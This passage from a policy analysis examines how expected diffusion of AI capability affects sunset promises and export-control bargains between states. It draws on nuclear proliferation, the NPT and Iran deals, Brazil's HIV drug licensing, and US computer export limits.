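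Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks in order to cooperate. Sending chips in year one, before the incumbent knows whether the excluded state will keep its side of the deal, would be a risk of that kind. But early chips probably wouldn't show that the incumbent is sincere. An incumbent that plans to break the sunset gains more from the deal than an honest one, because it gets the excluded state's restraint and never gives up the capability, so it would be willing to send the chips too. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, make this argument about a US assurance that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. The excluded state should still take the chips, which are useful to it whatever the incumbent intends.

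Patell and Guest see more potential in costs that a government recovers if it keeps its word, such as assets it places in escrow and forfeits if it does not. For a denial sunset, the deposit would have to exceed what the incumbents lose by releasing the capability when the date arrives. If they lose 10 a year, that loss is 50 in year five when k is 0.1, and 17 when k is 0.5. Expected diffusion therefore reduces the deposit needed to back the promise, but it also makes the promise worth less.

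Patell and Guest worry about the opposite trend, in which a country that becomes much more powerful through AI may no longer care about a penalty that seemed large when it made the promise. They also point out that governments change, and that voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign rival if their own country seems to benefit. An incumbent could reduce this danger by writing the end date into law, so that its controls lapse unless legislators vote to renew them. The strongest version would be irreversible, such as supplying chips now with built-in limits that switch off in year five without anyone's approval. Patell and Guest consider similar hardware for other purposes and cite an estimate that it may take several years to develop.

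If the state doubts that the incumbents will honor the sunset, it should reduce the value in proportion. A 50% chance that they honor it turns 18.4 into 9.2. The state should use the chance that they honor it if the capability has not yet spread, because the promise is worth something only in that case. Suppose the incumbents always lift the denial when diffusion has made it pointless, but do so only a quarter of the time otherwise. If k is 0.1, they will keep the promise about 55% of the time. Multiplying 18.4 by 55% gives about 10, but the correct value is a quarter of 18.4, or 4.6.

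The past behavior of incumbents can mislead a state for the same reason. The United States once classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), knowledge of encryption spread through academic publication and open-source software, industry pressed for change, and the government had largely dismantled the restrictions by 2000. This shows that an incumbent will drop a control that has stopped working, but it is little evidence of whether one would keep a promise to give up a control that still works.

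Restraint sunsets need less trust than denial sunsets in one respect, because the state's duty ends on the agreed date unless somebody acts to extend it. A denial sunset requires the incumbents to act, for example by approving exports, and they can delay. The incumbents can still break their promise on a restraint sunset by threatening new sanctions, but they would have to start a new dispute instead of simply doing nothing. The best-known case is the limits on Iran's nuclear programme that had expiry dates, which the next section discusses.

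### What is left after diffusion

Diffusion removes the part of the promise that concerned access to the capability, but the formula for a denial sunset treats the whole promise as worthless once the capability has spread. A state with a downloaded model may still want to buy chips openly, get technical support, or use newer systems than the one that reached it. Suppose these are worth 2 a year to it after diffusion, compared with 10 a year for the capability itself. With k at 0.5 and S at five years, the promise is then worth 12.8 instead of 0.8, so smaller benefits that continue after diffusion can account for most of its value.

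Legal permission is the clearest example. Suppose the state could use the capability without permission but would suffer penalties of f a year, such as lost trade or lost access to chips. If f is less than b, the state uses the capability and accepts the penalties, so permission saves it f a year. If f is more than b, the state abstains, and permission is worth b a year. With D at two years and S at five, penalties of 4 a year make permission worth 24.3, and penalties of 10 or more make it worth 60.7. The restraint formula applies when penalties are high enough to make the state keep its duty. With no penalties, the sunset is worth nothing to a state willing to break its word.

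The value of permission therefore depends on what the treaty does to states that act without it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would impose heavy burdens on a state that leaves. The treaty would have no end date, and a state would have to give twelve months' notice before withdrawing. During that time it would help the others certify that it could not build or run dangerous systems afterwards. It would also give up its right to AI infrastructure and face protective actions if it took up dangerous AI work. The draft mentions chips that stop working unless several parties keep approving them, which would let the remaining members disable a departing state's hardware. Under such terms, an excluded state should value a lawful end to its duty at close to the full 60.7, even if it could easily obtain the capability.

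Legal status can also stay in dispute long after a state has the capability. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and has since built nuclear weapons. Finke notes that many other parties do not recognize the withdrawal and the United States, among others, considers North Korea in violation of the treaty. North Korea has kept its weapons despite the dispute, so its legal status matters mainly because it affects how other governments treat the country. A state such as Brazil or Kenya, which depends more on open trade, would probably lose more by using a capability unlawfully.

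The value of equal status is harder to estimate. Even after the capability spreads, states can still object to the rules if those rules treat them unequally. For a government that cares about equal status, an end to its special duty would have some value even if it never used the capability. *Sovereign by necessity?* recalls that Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, and suggests that states supplying AI to others should study why. A state that wants its own system will prefer permission to build one to a promise of access.

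Permission is worth less to a state that could act without it undetected. A ministry that runs a published model on a few processors may face no penalties because nobody can detect it. A state that needs a large data centre cannot hide it for long. The same treaty clause could therefore be worth almost nothing to the ministry and nearly the full value of the capability to the state with the data centre.

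## What did the expected spread of nuclear weapons do to nuclear bargains?

In an October 1960 debate, John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have "a nuclear capacity" by the end of 1964 (Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003). As president in March 1963, he feared there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Gard, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, 2012). In 1968, the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast as many as 28 (Graham, *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty*).

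| Forecast | Nuclear states expected | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy in 1960, for the end of 1964 | 10 to 20 | 5 |
| Kennedy in 1963, for 1970 | 10 | 6 |
| Kennedy in 1963, for 1975 | 15 to 20 | 7 |
| Atomic Energy Commission in 1968, no date | up to 28 | 9 in 2026 |

The actual counts of nuclear-armed states include Israel from 1967, although it has never declared its weapons, and India from its first test in 1974. *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (Geo News, 2026) lists today's nine as Russia, the United States, France, the United Kingdom, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

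Forecasts that named countries did little better. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, a secret study that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, gave Kennedy in 1963 named eight states that might have the bomb by 1973. China and Israel had it by then, India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa built six warheads and later dismantled them. Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany never built any. An American intelligence estimate, *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), also assessed eight candidates, and five of them (Japan, Sweden, Canada, Italy and West Germany) still have no nuclear weapons.

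American intelligence had earlier made the opposite mistake, judging in 1949 that the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb by mid-1953. The Soviets tested one within months. They had already turned down the first nuclear bargain, the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled the raw materials and run all dangerous nuclear work. Hatz reports one explanation, that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, wrote decades later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew that Truman would not give up his. This is a clear case of an excluded state refusing restraint when it was close to having a bomb, but distrust probably mattered at least as much as the timing.

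A low count of nuclear states does not by itself show that the forecasters of the 1960s were wrong. Kennedy's 1963 remark, as quoted in Time's *Week of Mar. 29, 1963*, included the condition "unless we are successful", so he may have been right about what would happen if nobody tried to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. The 1960 forecast is a clearer failure. Its deadline passed more than three years before the NPT opened for signature, so the treaty cannot be the reason there were only five nuclear states.

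### Why the bomb spread slowly

Most forecasters asked which countries could build a bomb. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making one once it was able to. The forecasters were not far off about how many countries would be able to build one. Asterisk counts about two dozen countries with some nuclear latency (an unused ability to build the bomb). Adding the nine armed states gives more than the 28 the Atomic Energy Commission forecast. The forecasters did not expect so many governments to weigh the costs and benefits and decide against building one.

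According to VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019* (2020), the states that looked able to follow France and China within ten years were American allies such as Japan and Italy, armed neutrals (Sweden and Switzerland), or parties to regional conflicts such as India. None of those allies or neutrals ever built a bomb. Forecasters would have done better to ask which governments felt unprotected than to count reactors.

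The superpowers made protection conditional on restraint. Washington renewed its security guarantees to allies in Europe and Asia that did without the bomb, and Moscow suppressed nuclear ambitions in the Warsaw Pact. Building a bomb also became harder. After India's test, the exporting countries agreed on a list of items they would sell only if the buyer accepted inspections, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group set guidelines for sensitive exports. The UN imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. Even so, a determined state could succeed, as Pakistan did after Zulfikar Ali Bhutto said his people would "eat grass or leaves" if necessary.

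The treaty's own effect is hard to separate from all this. Asterisk compares the early NPT to a white picket fence because its verification was weak and many of the states that mattered stayed out. Graham, who was general counsel of the American arms control agency, gave it more credit, arguing in 1989 that it had turned getting the bomb from an act of national pride into one of international outlawry. He said this was why India had tested in secret and called its device peaceful, and he noted that India had not developed weapons since. India tested several in 1998, so the stigma may have delayed it without stopping it.

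The treaty could also change what a state wanted. A government has less need of the bomb when its neighbours have credibly given it up, and all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined a regional ban that opened for signature in 1967. Even a state that signed nothing would have faced tighter export controls and fewer nuclear-armed neighbours because others had signed. Incumbents that had based their concessions on the 1963 forecasts would have given too much to several governments that turned out not to want the bomb very much.

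At the time, nobody could be sure that restraint would last. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* recounts a State Department analyst's warning that treaty members could lawfully reach "nuclear pregnancy", withdraw, and quickly build a weapon. North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal. The analyst proposed that the United States maintain its presence around the world so that vulnerable countries would not feel pushed towards the bomb, which would make its alliances part of what it gave in exchange for the treaty.

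### A treaty with a 25-year term

The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the NPT and at first wanted it to last indefinitely, like the partial test ban of 1963. Other countries wanted a fixed, renewable term. The compromise, Article X.2, called for a conference 25 years after the treaty took effect to decide by majority vote whether to continue it indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, says Italy, Germany and other Western European governments insisted on the limited term because they were unsure the regime would work.

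Italy and West Germany were also on the 1963 list of candidates. Two states that could have built the bomb fairly soon therefore helped to put the limited term into the treaty, as the leverage claim predicts. But they were important allies too, so their influence did not come only from their ability to build a bomb.

By the late 1980s, governments were arguing about whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would expire in 1995. Rajiv Gandhi, the prime minister of India, which had not signed the treaty, told the United Nations that it would expire. Nigeria, a member, also spoke of the treaty expiring, and warned that some states might have no incentive to support an extension unless the nuclear powers made binding promises not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against them. Graham replied that if the 1995 conference failed to agree, or if states boycotted it, the treaty would continue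 until a majority decided otherwise. He also argued that the conference could not attach new conditions to an extension.

The two sides disagreed about what would happen if the talks deadlocked. If deadlock ended the treaty, the nuclear powers would have had to make concessions to save it. If deadlock left it in force, a state that held out would have gained very little. Graham, an American official, had an obvious interest in the second reading, and he acknowledged that the first could strengthen the critics' bargaining position. An AI treaty with a renewal date should state what happens if the parties fail to agree, because that can matter more than the date.

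### What non-nuclear states got in 1995

Many non-nuclear states, particularly in the Non-Aligned Movement, feared that extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely would let the nuclear powers keep their arsenals forever. According to the Acronym Institute, many of them saw the five-yearly reviews and a periodic vote on extension as their only leverage over those powers. Some proposed rolling 25-year extensions.

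The opponents of indefinite extension lost the argument. Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995) describes how four of the nuclear powers and their allies campaigned for indefinite extension and increased the pressure on smaller states in the final months. The opposition fragmented, and halfway through the conference a majority for indefinite extension looked certain. Threatening to vote to end the treaty would also have been a weak tactic, since ending it would have released the members' neighbours from its limits too.

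The non-nuclear states could still bargain with their agreement to extend the treaty without a vote. A narrow majority would have damaged the treaty's authority, and without concessions perhaps a third of the parties would have refused to agree. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell 2020) describes the package that Indonesia and South Africa proposed and the conference adopted. Members would hold a review every five years, with preparatory meetings, and would measure progress against a set of principles. The nuclear powers agreed to aim for a complete test ban by 1996, to seek negotiations on a treaty about fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that bombs need), and to pursue "systematic and progressive efforts" to cut their arsenals. A separate resolution endorsed a Middle East free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. The Acronym Institute reports that the Arab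 states, led by Egypt, had made any agreement on extension conditional on progress over Israel's arsenal.

The non-nuclear states therefore received mostly promises in return for a permanent treaty, and the parties immediately disagreed about how binding those promises were. Graham, by then an ambassador, told reporters that the extension was legally binding and the principles only politically binding. Indonesia's ambassador said the three decisions were of equal importance, and Iran's called the result a "conditional indefinite extension". France and China had agreed to "exercise utmost restraint" on nuclear testing until the test ban was complete, but both tested within months. One diplomat from the non-nuclear side told the Acronym Institute, "We should have held out for the moratorium language".

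Negotiators finished the test ban in 1996, but it has not entered into force. There is still no treaty on fissile material and no such zone in the Middle East. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that Arab states still say the resolution was their reason for accepting indefinite extension. The package also supported a rule that new nuclear supplies should go only to countries that put all their nuclear material under inspection. Kimball and Rydell say many suppliers ignored the rule after the United States moved in 2005 to expand nuclear cooperation with India. India, which had the bomb and had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, gained some of the trade that members had received for giving the bomb up.

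Non-nuclear states can still block consensus at NPT reviews, but this gives them little leverage because the treaty continues anyway. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, says the 2026 review failed over a single regional issue, Iran, much as the previous two had over other regions. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds that members were still divided in November over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

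The 1995 bargain is better evidence about renewal than about diffusion, because most of the treaty's members had no prospect of a bomb. They had leverage because the nuclear powers needed them to renew the treaty, and once they had agreed to renew it, the nuclear powers had less reason to keep their promises. An excluded state in the same position could keep a renewal vote or ask for benefits before giving it up.

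### Iran and the limits that were due to expire

The 2015 deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, restrained Iran's nuclear program with limits that were set to expire. Iran accepted limits on enrichment, which raises the share of easily split uranium from under 1% to a few percent for most power reactors or about 90% for weapons. In return, the United States, the European Union and the UN lifted sanctions. The main limits had different end dates, counted here from January 2016, when the deal took effect.

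| Limit on Iran | Length | Due to end |
|---|---|---|
| 5,060 older centrifuges (enriching machines) in use | 10 years | 2026 |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67%, and a stockpile of at most 300 kg | 15 years | 2031 |
| Monitoring of centrifuge parts | 20 years | 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | 2041 |
| Promise never to seek nuclear weapons | Permanent | Never |

Iran already knew how to enrich uranium. John Kerry, the American secretary of state, told the Senate in July 2015 that neither bombs nor sanctions could take that knowledge away. The administration estimated that Iran was two or three months from having enough material for a bomb, and that the deal's limits would extend this to about a year for at least a decade. President Obama conceded in an NPR interview in April 2015 that by year 13, 14 or 15 the time could shrink almost to zero. He argued that a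 later president would have the same options against Iran, and more information. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told Congress in March that a decade was a very short time for a nation and that the expiring limits would pave Iran's way to the bomb.

The end dates gave Iran future permission, since the text promised that its programme would eventually be treated like that of any other non-nuclear member of the NPT. Using the last section's figures, a state that already had the capability would value a release in year 10 at 37 out of 100 and a release in year 15 at 22. Netanyahu attacked the deal because those dates gave Iran something valuable. The dispute is strong evidence against applying the cheap-sunset claim to restraint sunsets, because Iran had the know-how long before any of the dates and both sides still thought the dates mattered.

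None of the enrichment limits in the table survived until its end date. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, less than two and a half years into the deal, and restored severe sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then began to exceed them, and from 2021 it enriched some uranium to 60%. In September 2025, Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions, which Iran, Russia and China rejected as unlawful. Iran declared the deal over that October. In hindsight, Iranian officials in 2015 had more reason to worry about whether the sanctions relief would last than to value the end dates highly.

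When the United States and Iran negotiated again, they argued over how long Iran should restrict its nuclear programme. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. KIOS's *U.S.-Iran nuclear talks wrap up with no announcement of a deal* (2026) reports that much of the programme was in ruins, though the full damage was unclear. At talks in Geneva in February 2026, the United States wanted a permanent agreement with no phased end dates, according to i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment*. Iranian officials described a plan to suspend most nuclear activity for three to five years and then join a regional consortium, keeping only very low enrichment for medical research.

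The war that began on February 28 ended those talks, and American terms then seem to have softened. Weiss (2026), in *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran*, relays a report from May that Trump would accept a 20-year suspension with a "real" guarantee, and another from November that he had agreed to enrichment on Iranian soil up to 3.67%, the same cap as in 2015. By the last section's figures, freedom from restrictions after three to five years would be worth 61 to 74 out of 100, and after twenty years only 14. The first range is too high for Iran's offer, since the consortium would still have restricted Iran after the suspension, but the gap shows how far apart the two sides were.

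The November report is second-hand and may be wrong. Later that month, Trump said that Iran wanted a deal but not one he could accept, according to Khaleej Times' *Iran's Araghchi seeks diplomatic end to war; Trump deems proposed terms unacceptable* (2026), while Iran's foreign minister insisted on keeping its highly enriched uranium in the country. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that mediators were still trying to restart negotiations on December 1. A ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June had not settled the conflict, and the memorandum had collapsed in a dispute over the Strait of Hormuz. Iran's ability to disrupt shipping there now gives it leverage unrelated to uranium, so the latest terms are a poor measure of how much bargaining power its nuclear programme provides.

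### When being close to the bomb brings concessions

A state without nuclear weapons can use the possibility of building them to gain concessions. Volpe (2018), in *Threatening Proliferation*, describes a 1975 American intelligence assessment of allies that had tried this. Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea asked for more military help and firmer defence commitments, and Japan bargained for the return of Okinawa, which the United States handed back in 1972. The CIA expected more states to exploit their "threshold positions". Pakistan, North Korea, Egypt, Libya, Iran and Saudi Arabia later made similar threats.

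Volpe argues that a state's bargaining position is strongest when it first becomes able to produce fissile material, a point he calls the Goldilocks zone. Before then, its threat to build a weapon is not very credible. Further progress strengthens the threat but brings diminishing returns, because it also makes a promise of restraint harder to believe, and a large, mature programme is hard to reverse.

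In Bas and Coe's theory, deals come early or late in a nuclear programme but not in between. The theory is hard to compare with Volpe's because it is about when a deal happens, while his is about how much a state can extract. A first enrichment plant might count as an early stage for one government and as near success for another.

Iran partly fits Volpe's account. After its secret work was exposed, it set out in 2003 to turn the threat into an opportunity by seeking as much as it could get for cooperation, as a former spokesman for its negotiators put it. By 2015 it had thousands of centrifuges but almost no highly enriched uranium, and it won sanctions relief while keeping some enrichment. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, as estimated by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. This put it much closer to a weapon and led to an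 attack in the middle of negotiations.

The comparison does not prove the theory, because different American presidents held office in 2015 and 2025, Trump left the deal while Iran was still complying with it, and Iran faced protests at home by early 2026. Volpe's argument about reassurance is still relevant, since Iran's large stockpile has made its promises harder to accept. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that inspectors had not been allowed into the bombed sites, so nobody outside Iran can say how much of the stockpile survived. This gives the United States reason to demand stricter terms than in 2015.

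An excluded state that applied Volpe's advice to AI would negotiate soon after its first credible training run, before building a large programme. A state that relies on other countries' published models can't time its threat this way, because it does not decide when the capability arrives.

### Why fissile material makes the comparison weaker

Each nuclear weapon needs its own highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The IAEA's planning figure for a first bomb is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and making it takes specialised plants that inspectors know how to look for. A leaked bomb design doesn't provide this material, and a state's stockpile doesn't help its neighbour build a bomb unless the state hands some over.

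Hatz finds that several AI proposals treat chips as the counterpart of fissile material. The comparison works fairly well for training a frontier model, but badly once the weights can be copied. After 1974, exporters could make the bomb harder to get by controlling the supply of nuclear material and equipment. But once a developer publishes a model, the only scarce thing left to control is the hardware that runs it, and many states already have enough.

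McNamara's study expected the cost of getting a bomb to fall by a factor of two to five, whereas for AI even the slowest rate Barnett cites would cut costs fivefold in about eighteen months. By Asterisk's account, the nuclear regime took three decades to reach its present strength, and needed shocks such as India's test and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. At AI's pace, incumbents could not expect to have three decades to build a similar regime.

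The bomb also spread slowly in large part because governments chose not to build it, and that reason is the least likely to carry over to AI. A nuclear weapon doesn't help run a hospital or a tax office, so a government with a protector could do without one and lose little. AI has uses across the whole economy, as Hatz notes, and few governments will decide they do not want it. A security guarantee might persuade an ally to give up AI for cyberattacks, but it would not replace the economic growth the ally expected from a general model.

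Forecasting has a better record for AI than for nuclear weapons, at least over short periods. In 1963, Kennedy had only four nuclear states on which to base a forecast. AI researchers have watched open models match earlier closed ones many times, so an estimate of several months is unlikely to be wrong by decades while developers keep publishing. Estimates are less reliable for a capability whose weights nobody releases, or one that needs tens of thousands of chips to run as well as to train. Incumbents could control the hardware for such a capability much as they controlled enrichment equipment, and an excluded state that expected to have the capability within two years might still lack it after twenty.

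## What happened when buyers found another source of medicines, computers and AI chips?

Most states that did without the bomb had no other supplier. Buyers of medicines, computers and chips often have one, so trade disputes show more clearly how much an alternative matters in a negotiation. Brazil got cheaper HIV medicines by threatening to make its own, which fits the leverage claim. The United States eased its limits on computer exports once ordinary machines had reached the restricted performance levels, which is close to what the cheap-sunset claim describes. China's rejection of AI chips that Washington had cleared for sale is the best recent evidence on refusal. These cases are only partly comparable to a nonproliferation bargain, because the sellers wanted to sell and nobody asked the buyers to go without.

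### Brazil and the price of HIV medicines

Brazil has offered free HIV treatment to everyone who needs it since 1996. The next year it began to recognise patents on medicines, so its state laboratories could go on making older HIV drugs but had to leave the newer ones to foreign companies. Brazil could get around this with a compulsory licence, which lets a government make or import a patented medicine without the patent holder's consent, in return for a royalty. World Trade Organization rules allow such licences, normally after the government has tried to agree terms with the holder.

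Early in 2001, Brazil threatened to break the American company Merck's patents on two HIV drugs and start local production by June, according to The Pharma Letter's *Merck & Co cuts AIDS drug prices in Brazil*. Merck cut its prices in March. In August, talks with the Swiss company Roche over the AIDS drug nelfinavir broke down. The Independent's *Brazil moves to break patent on Aids drug* reported that Brazil wanted a 40% discount and Roche had offered 13%. The health minister announced that Brazil would license the drug and have its own version by February 2002. The following week, Roche agreed to the 40% discount.

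Prices in the table are in US dollars. The 2001 figures come from *Brazil Wins Fight Over Prices of Merck AIDS Drugs* (The New York Times, 2001) and *Brazil Gets Roche to Cut Price of Drug* (Los Angeles Times), and the 2007 figures come from *Brazil Takes Steps To Import Cheaper AIDS Drug Under Trade Law* (Gerhardsen, 2007).

| Drug | Date | Before | After | Brazil's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
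| Indinavir, 400 mg (Merck) | March 2001 | 1.33 | 0.47 | Own production by June |
| Efavirenz, 200 mg (Merck) | March 2001 | 2.06 | 0.84 | Own production by June |
| Nelfinavir, per pill (Roche) | August 2001 | 1.07 | 0.64 | Own production by February 2002 |
| Efavirenz, per tablet (Merck) | May 2007 | 1.59 | 0.45, from other makers | Indian versions already on sale |

In 2001, Brazil's own versions of these drugs were still some months away. Its threat to make them was believable because state laboratories already made eight of the twelve drugs in the standard treatment. The expectation that Brazil would soon have its own versions was enough to win price cuts of 40% to 65%.

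Nunn, Fonseca and colleagues (2007), in *Evolution of Antiretroviral Drug Costs in Brazil*, estimate that lower prices for patented drugs saved Brazil $1.2 billion between 2001 and 2005. That overstates what the threats achieved, because competition was lowering prices in many countries at the time. Comparing Brazil with other middle-income countries is a better test, and the results are mixed. In 2006, Brazil paid $580 per patient per year for efavirenz, 17% less than Merck's price for countries with similar incomes and infection rates. It paid 72% less than others for the combination of lopinavir and ritonavir, but 12% more for tenofovir.

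The timing of competition explains part of the difference. Nunn and colleagues find that Brazil did best where generic versions were beginning to appear, and had little bargaining power over the newest drugs, which often face no generic competitor for several years. It did less well on atazanavir, which had no approved generic. The outside option principle predicts this, since an alternative that is years away is worth less to the buyer than the seller's current offer. *Modeling HIV/AIDS Drug Price Determinants in Brazil* (Meiners, Sagaon-Teyssier and colleagues, 2011), a study of 378 purchases from 1996 to 2009, also concluded that patent holders set their prices to deter licensing threats and generic competition.

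### When Brazil used its alternative

By 2007, nearly 65,000 Brazilians were taking efavirenz, and three Indian companies had World Health Organization approval to supply it. Brazil had been negotiating with Merck since November 2006, according to aidsmap's *Brazil issues compulsory license on efavirenz*. In April it gave Merck seven days to match the price the company had recently offered Thailand. Merck instead offered a 30% discount, which brought the price to about $1.11 a tablet. Brazil rejected the offer and issued its first compulsory licence the next day.

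MSF's *AIDS DRUGS* gives the yearly cost per patient. Brazil was paying $580, and Merck offered $400. Brazil said it would have agreed to the Thai price of $237, and the Indian version cost about $165. If Brazil was telling the truth about the price it would accept, it was willing to pay at least $72 more per patient than the Indian price to avoid a licence, but not $235 more. For 65,000 patients, avoiding a licence was therefore worth between about $4.7 million and $15 million a year to the government.

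Merck could apparently have matched the $237, because it offered Thailand that price and said it made no profit on it. It argued that Brazil, as the world's twelfth-largest economy, could afford more than poorer countries. It may also have feared that other middle-income customers would ask for the same discount, or thought that Brazil was bluffing. Gaëlle Krikorian, a French researcher whom Gerhardsen interviewed, said that Brazil's threats had lost some of their power because none had ever led to a licence. Merck may therefore have thought Brazil's bargaining position was weaker, even though its alternative had improved.

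After the licence, Brazil imported efavirenz from India, and the drug's share of the ministry's spending on HIV medicines fell from 11% in 2006 to 4%, according to KFF Health News' *Brazil To Produce Generic Version of Merck's Antiretroviral Efavirenz*. Brazil's own version was still not due until early 2009, so local production, the alternative it had threatened to use in 2001, was slower than importing.

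Carrying out the threat can hurt the buyer. Krikorian thought Brazil had held back for six years mainly because it feared an open conflict with the United States. Thailand had licensed efavirenz and two other drugs a few months earlier. The United States put it on a list of countries that protect patents poorly, and the drug company Abbott withdrew its applications to sell seven new medicines there.

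*The case for compulsory licensing during COVID-19* (Wong, 2020) reports that Thailand paid $676 a year for an Indian version of lopinavir and ritonavir after issuing a compulsory licence, while Brazil, which only threatened to issue one, negotiated a price of $1,380. Threatening to use an alternative may get a buyer only part of the saving that using it would bring, especially if the seller knows the buyer dreads carrying out the threat. The comparison is slightly unfair to Brazil because it had threatened to make drugs at home, and some of its own generics cost two to four times what other developing countries paid.

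Merck and Roche resembled AI incumbents in that they gave something up to keep a government from turning to another source. But they risked only profit, whereas an AI incumbent would also fear what the other state might do with the capability. Trade rules also allowed Brazil to turn to another source, while a state that broke an AI treaty could face penalties.

The medicines were also a true outside option, because Brazil got no benefit from cheap generics until it stopped buying from Merck. The spread of AI would benefit a state while talks went on, and no buyer in these cases had an alternative like that. The cases therefore cannot show whether diffusion helps a state when it is further away than the few months Brazil faced in 2001.

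### American limits on computer exports

In the 1990s, the United States required a licence to sell powerful computers to countries such as China and Russia, because their armed forces could use the machines to design weapons, break codes and manage battles. The requirement applied only above a performance threshold, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which successive presidents raised as computers improved.

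| Date | Threshold for countries such as China and Russia (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| Before January 2002 | 85,000 |
| From January 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold for military buyers rose 95-fold in six years, slightly more than doubling each year. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2003) reports that most new desktop computers in 2001 ran at between 2,000 and 6,000 MTOPS. If the threshold had stayed at its 1996 level, a company would have needed a licence to sell an ordinary office computer to the Chinese army.

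Buyers could also get round the limits by linking many uncontrolled computers into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, found that people had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from parts that anyone could buy, 2.5 times the threshold announced in August 2000. One Indian facility that advertised its clusters was on an American list of foreign buyers thought likely to divert goods to weapons programmes. GAO judged the system ineffective because it controlled single machines.

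Suppose that in 1996 Washington had offered China a denial sunset, promising to raise the limit to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000 in return for restraint on some weapons programme. A Commerce Department advisory committee reported the 70,000 MTOPS clusters in May 1999, so diffusion would have made the promise obsolete more than a year before it came due. China would have gained little from the promise and the United States would have given up little by keeping it, as the cheap-sunset claim predicts.

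The promise would still have been worth something. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was harder to operate than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of separate jobs and move the data by hand. A buyer who could get a single large machine with support would have preferred it. Buying openly still had some advantages after the raw capability had spread, as it does when an AI model can be downloaded.

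### The foreign availability test

The case for raising the limits rested on foreign availability, the principle that a control should be loosened when buyers can get comparable goods elsewhere, because it then does little for security and costs exporters sales. A 1998 defence law required the president to justify each new threshold to Congress. He had to report to what extent other countries could supply computers at the new level, how armed forces could use them, and how that would affect American security.

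Governments applied the test loosely. A Stanford University study of foreign availability was a key element in the 1996 decision. According to GAO's *Export Controls*, the study concluded that the computers could no longer be controlled, because they were available worldwide and there were too few resources to control them, but it offered no empirical evidence for this. American companies still dominated world sales, as McLoughlin and Fergusson note, although they were not the only source. The president's July 1999 report covered two of the three topics that the law required, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999). The two reports of 2000 did not discuss clusters, the best argument for raising the threshold, or say how the military uses they identified would affect American security.

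The Defense Department's information on military uses came from a 1998 study, which admitted that neither its researchers nor the government knew enough to judge which countries could make good use of such computers. The military benefit probably varied a great deal from country to country. McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that the first atomic bombs were designed with slide rules, and that simulating a nuclear explosion takes secret data from real tests as well as a fast computer. A state that had never tested a bomb would therefore have gained little. China had tested, so better computers might have helped it develop smaller warheads with fewer tests. A single threshold for about fifty countries could therefore do the United States almost no harm in most cases but considerable harm in China's.

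The clusters that exceeded the threshold in 2000 already existed, but the report that justified the 2002 rise to 190,000 MTOPS relied partly on future machines. These were systems with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which were expected to flood the market in early 2002. According to IT World Canada's *GAO*, the auditors concluded that the government had not adequately justified the increase. It may still have been reasonable, since clusters had to improve by about 45% a year to grow from 70,000 MTOPS in May 1999 to 190,000 by January 2002, which was not an unusual rate for computers then. But nobody seems to have checked, and an incumbent that gives up a control because it expects diffusion suffers the consequences if the forecast is wrong.

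This case is the least like a bargain, because the United States raised its thresholds on its own and asked for nothing in return. It shows that a country can relax an outdated control without giving up much, but it provides little evidence about whether such a concession could persuade another country to show restraint. The pressure from exporters suggests that it could not have. American companies wanted the limits raised so they could sell more, and a foreign government had no reason to offer anything in return for a change that Washington was going to make for its own industry.

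### Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips

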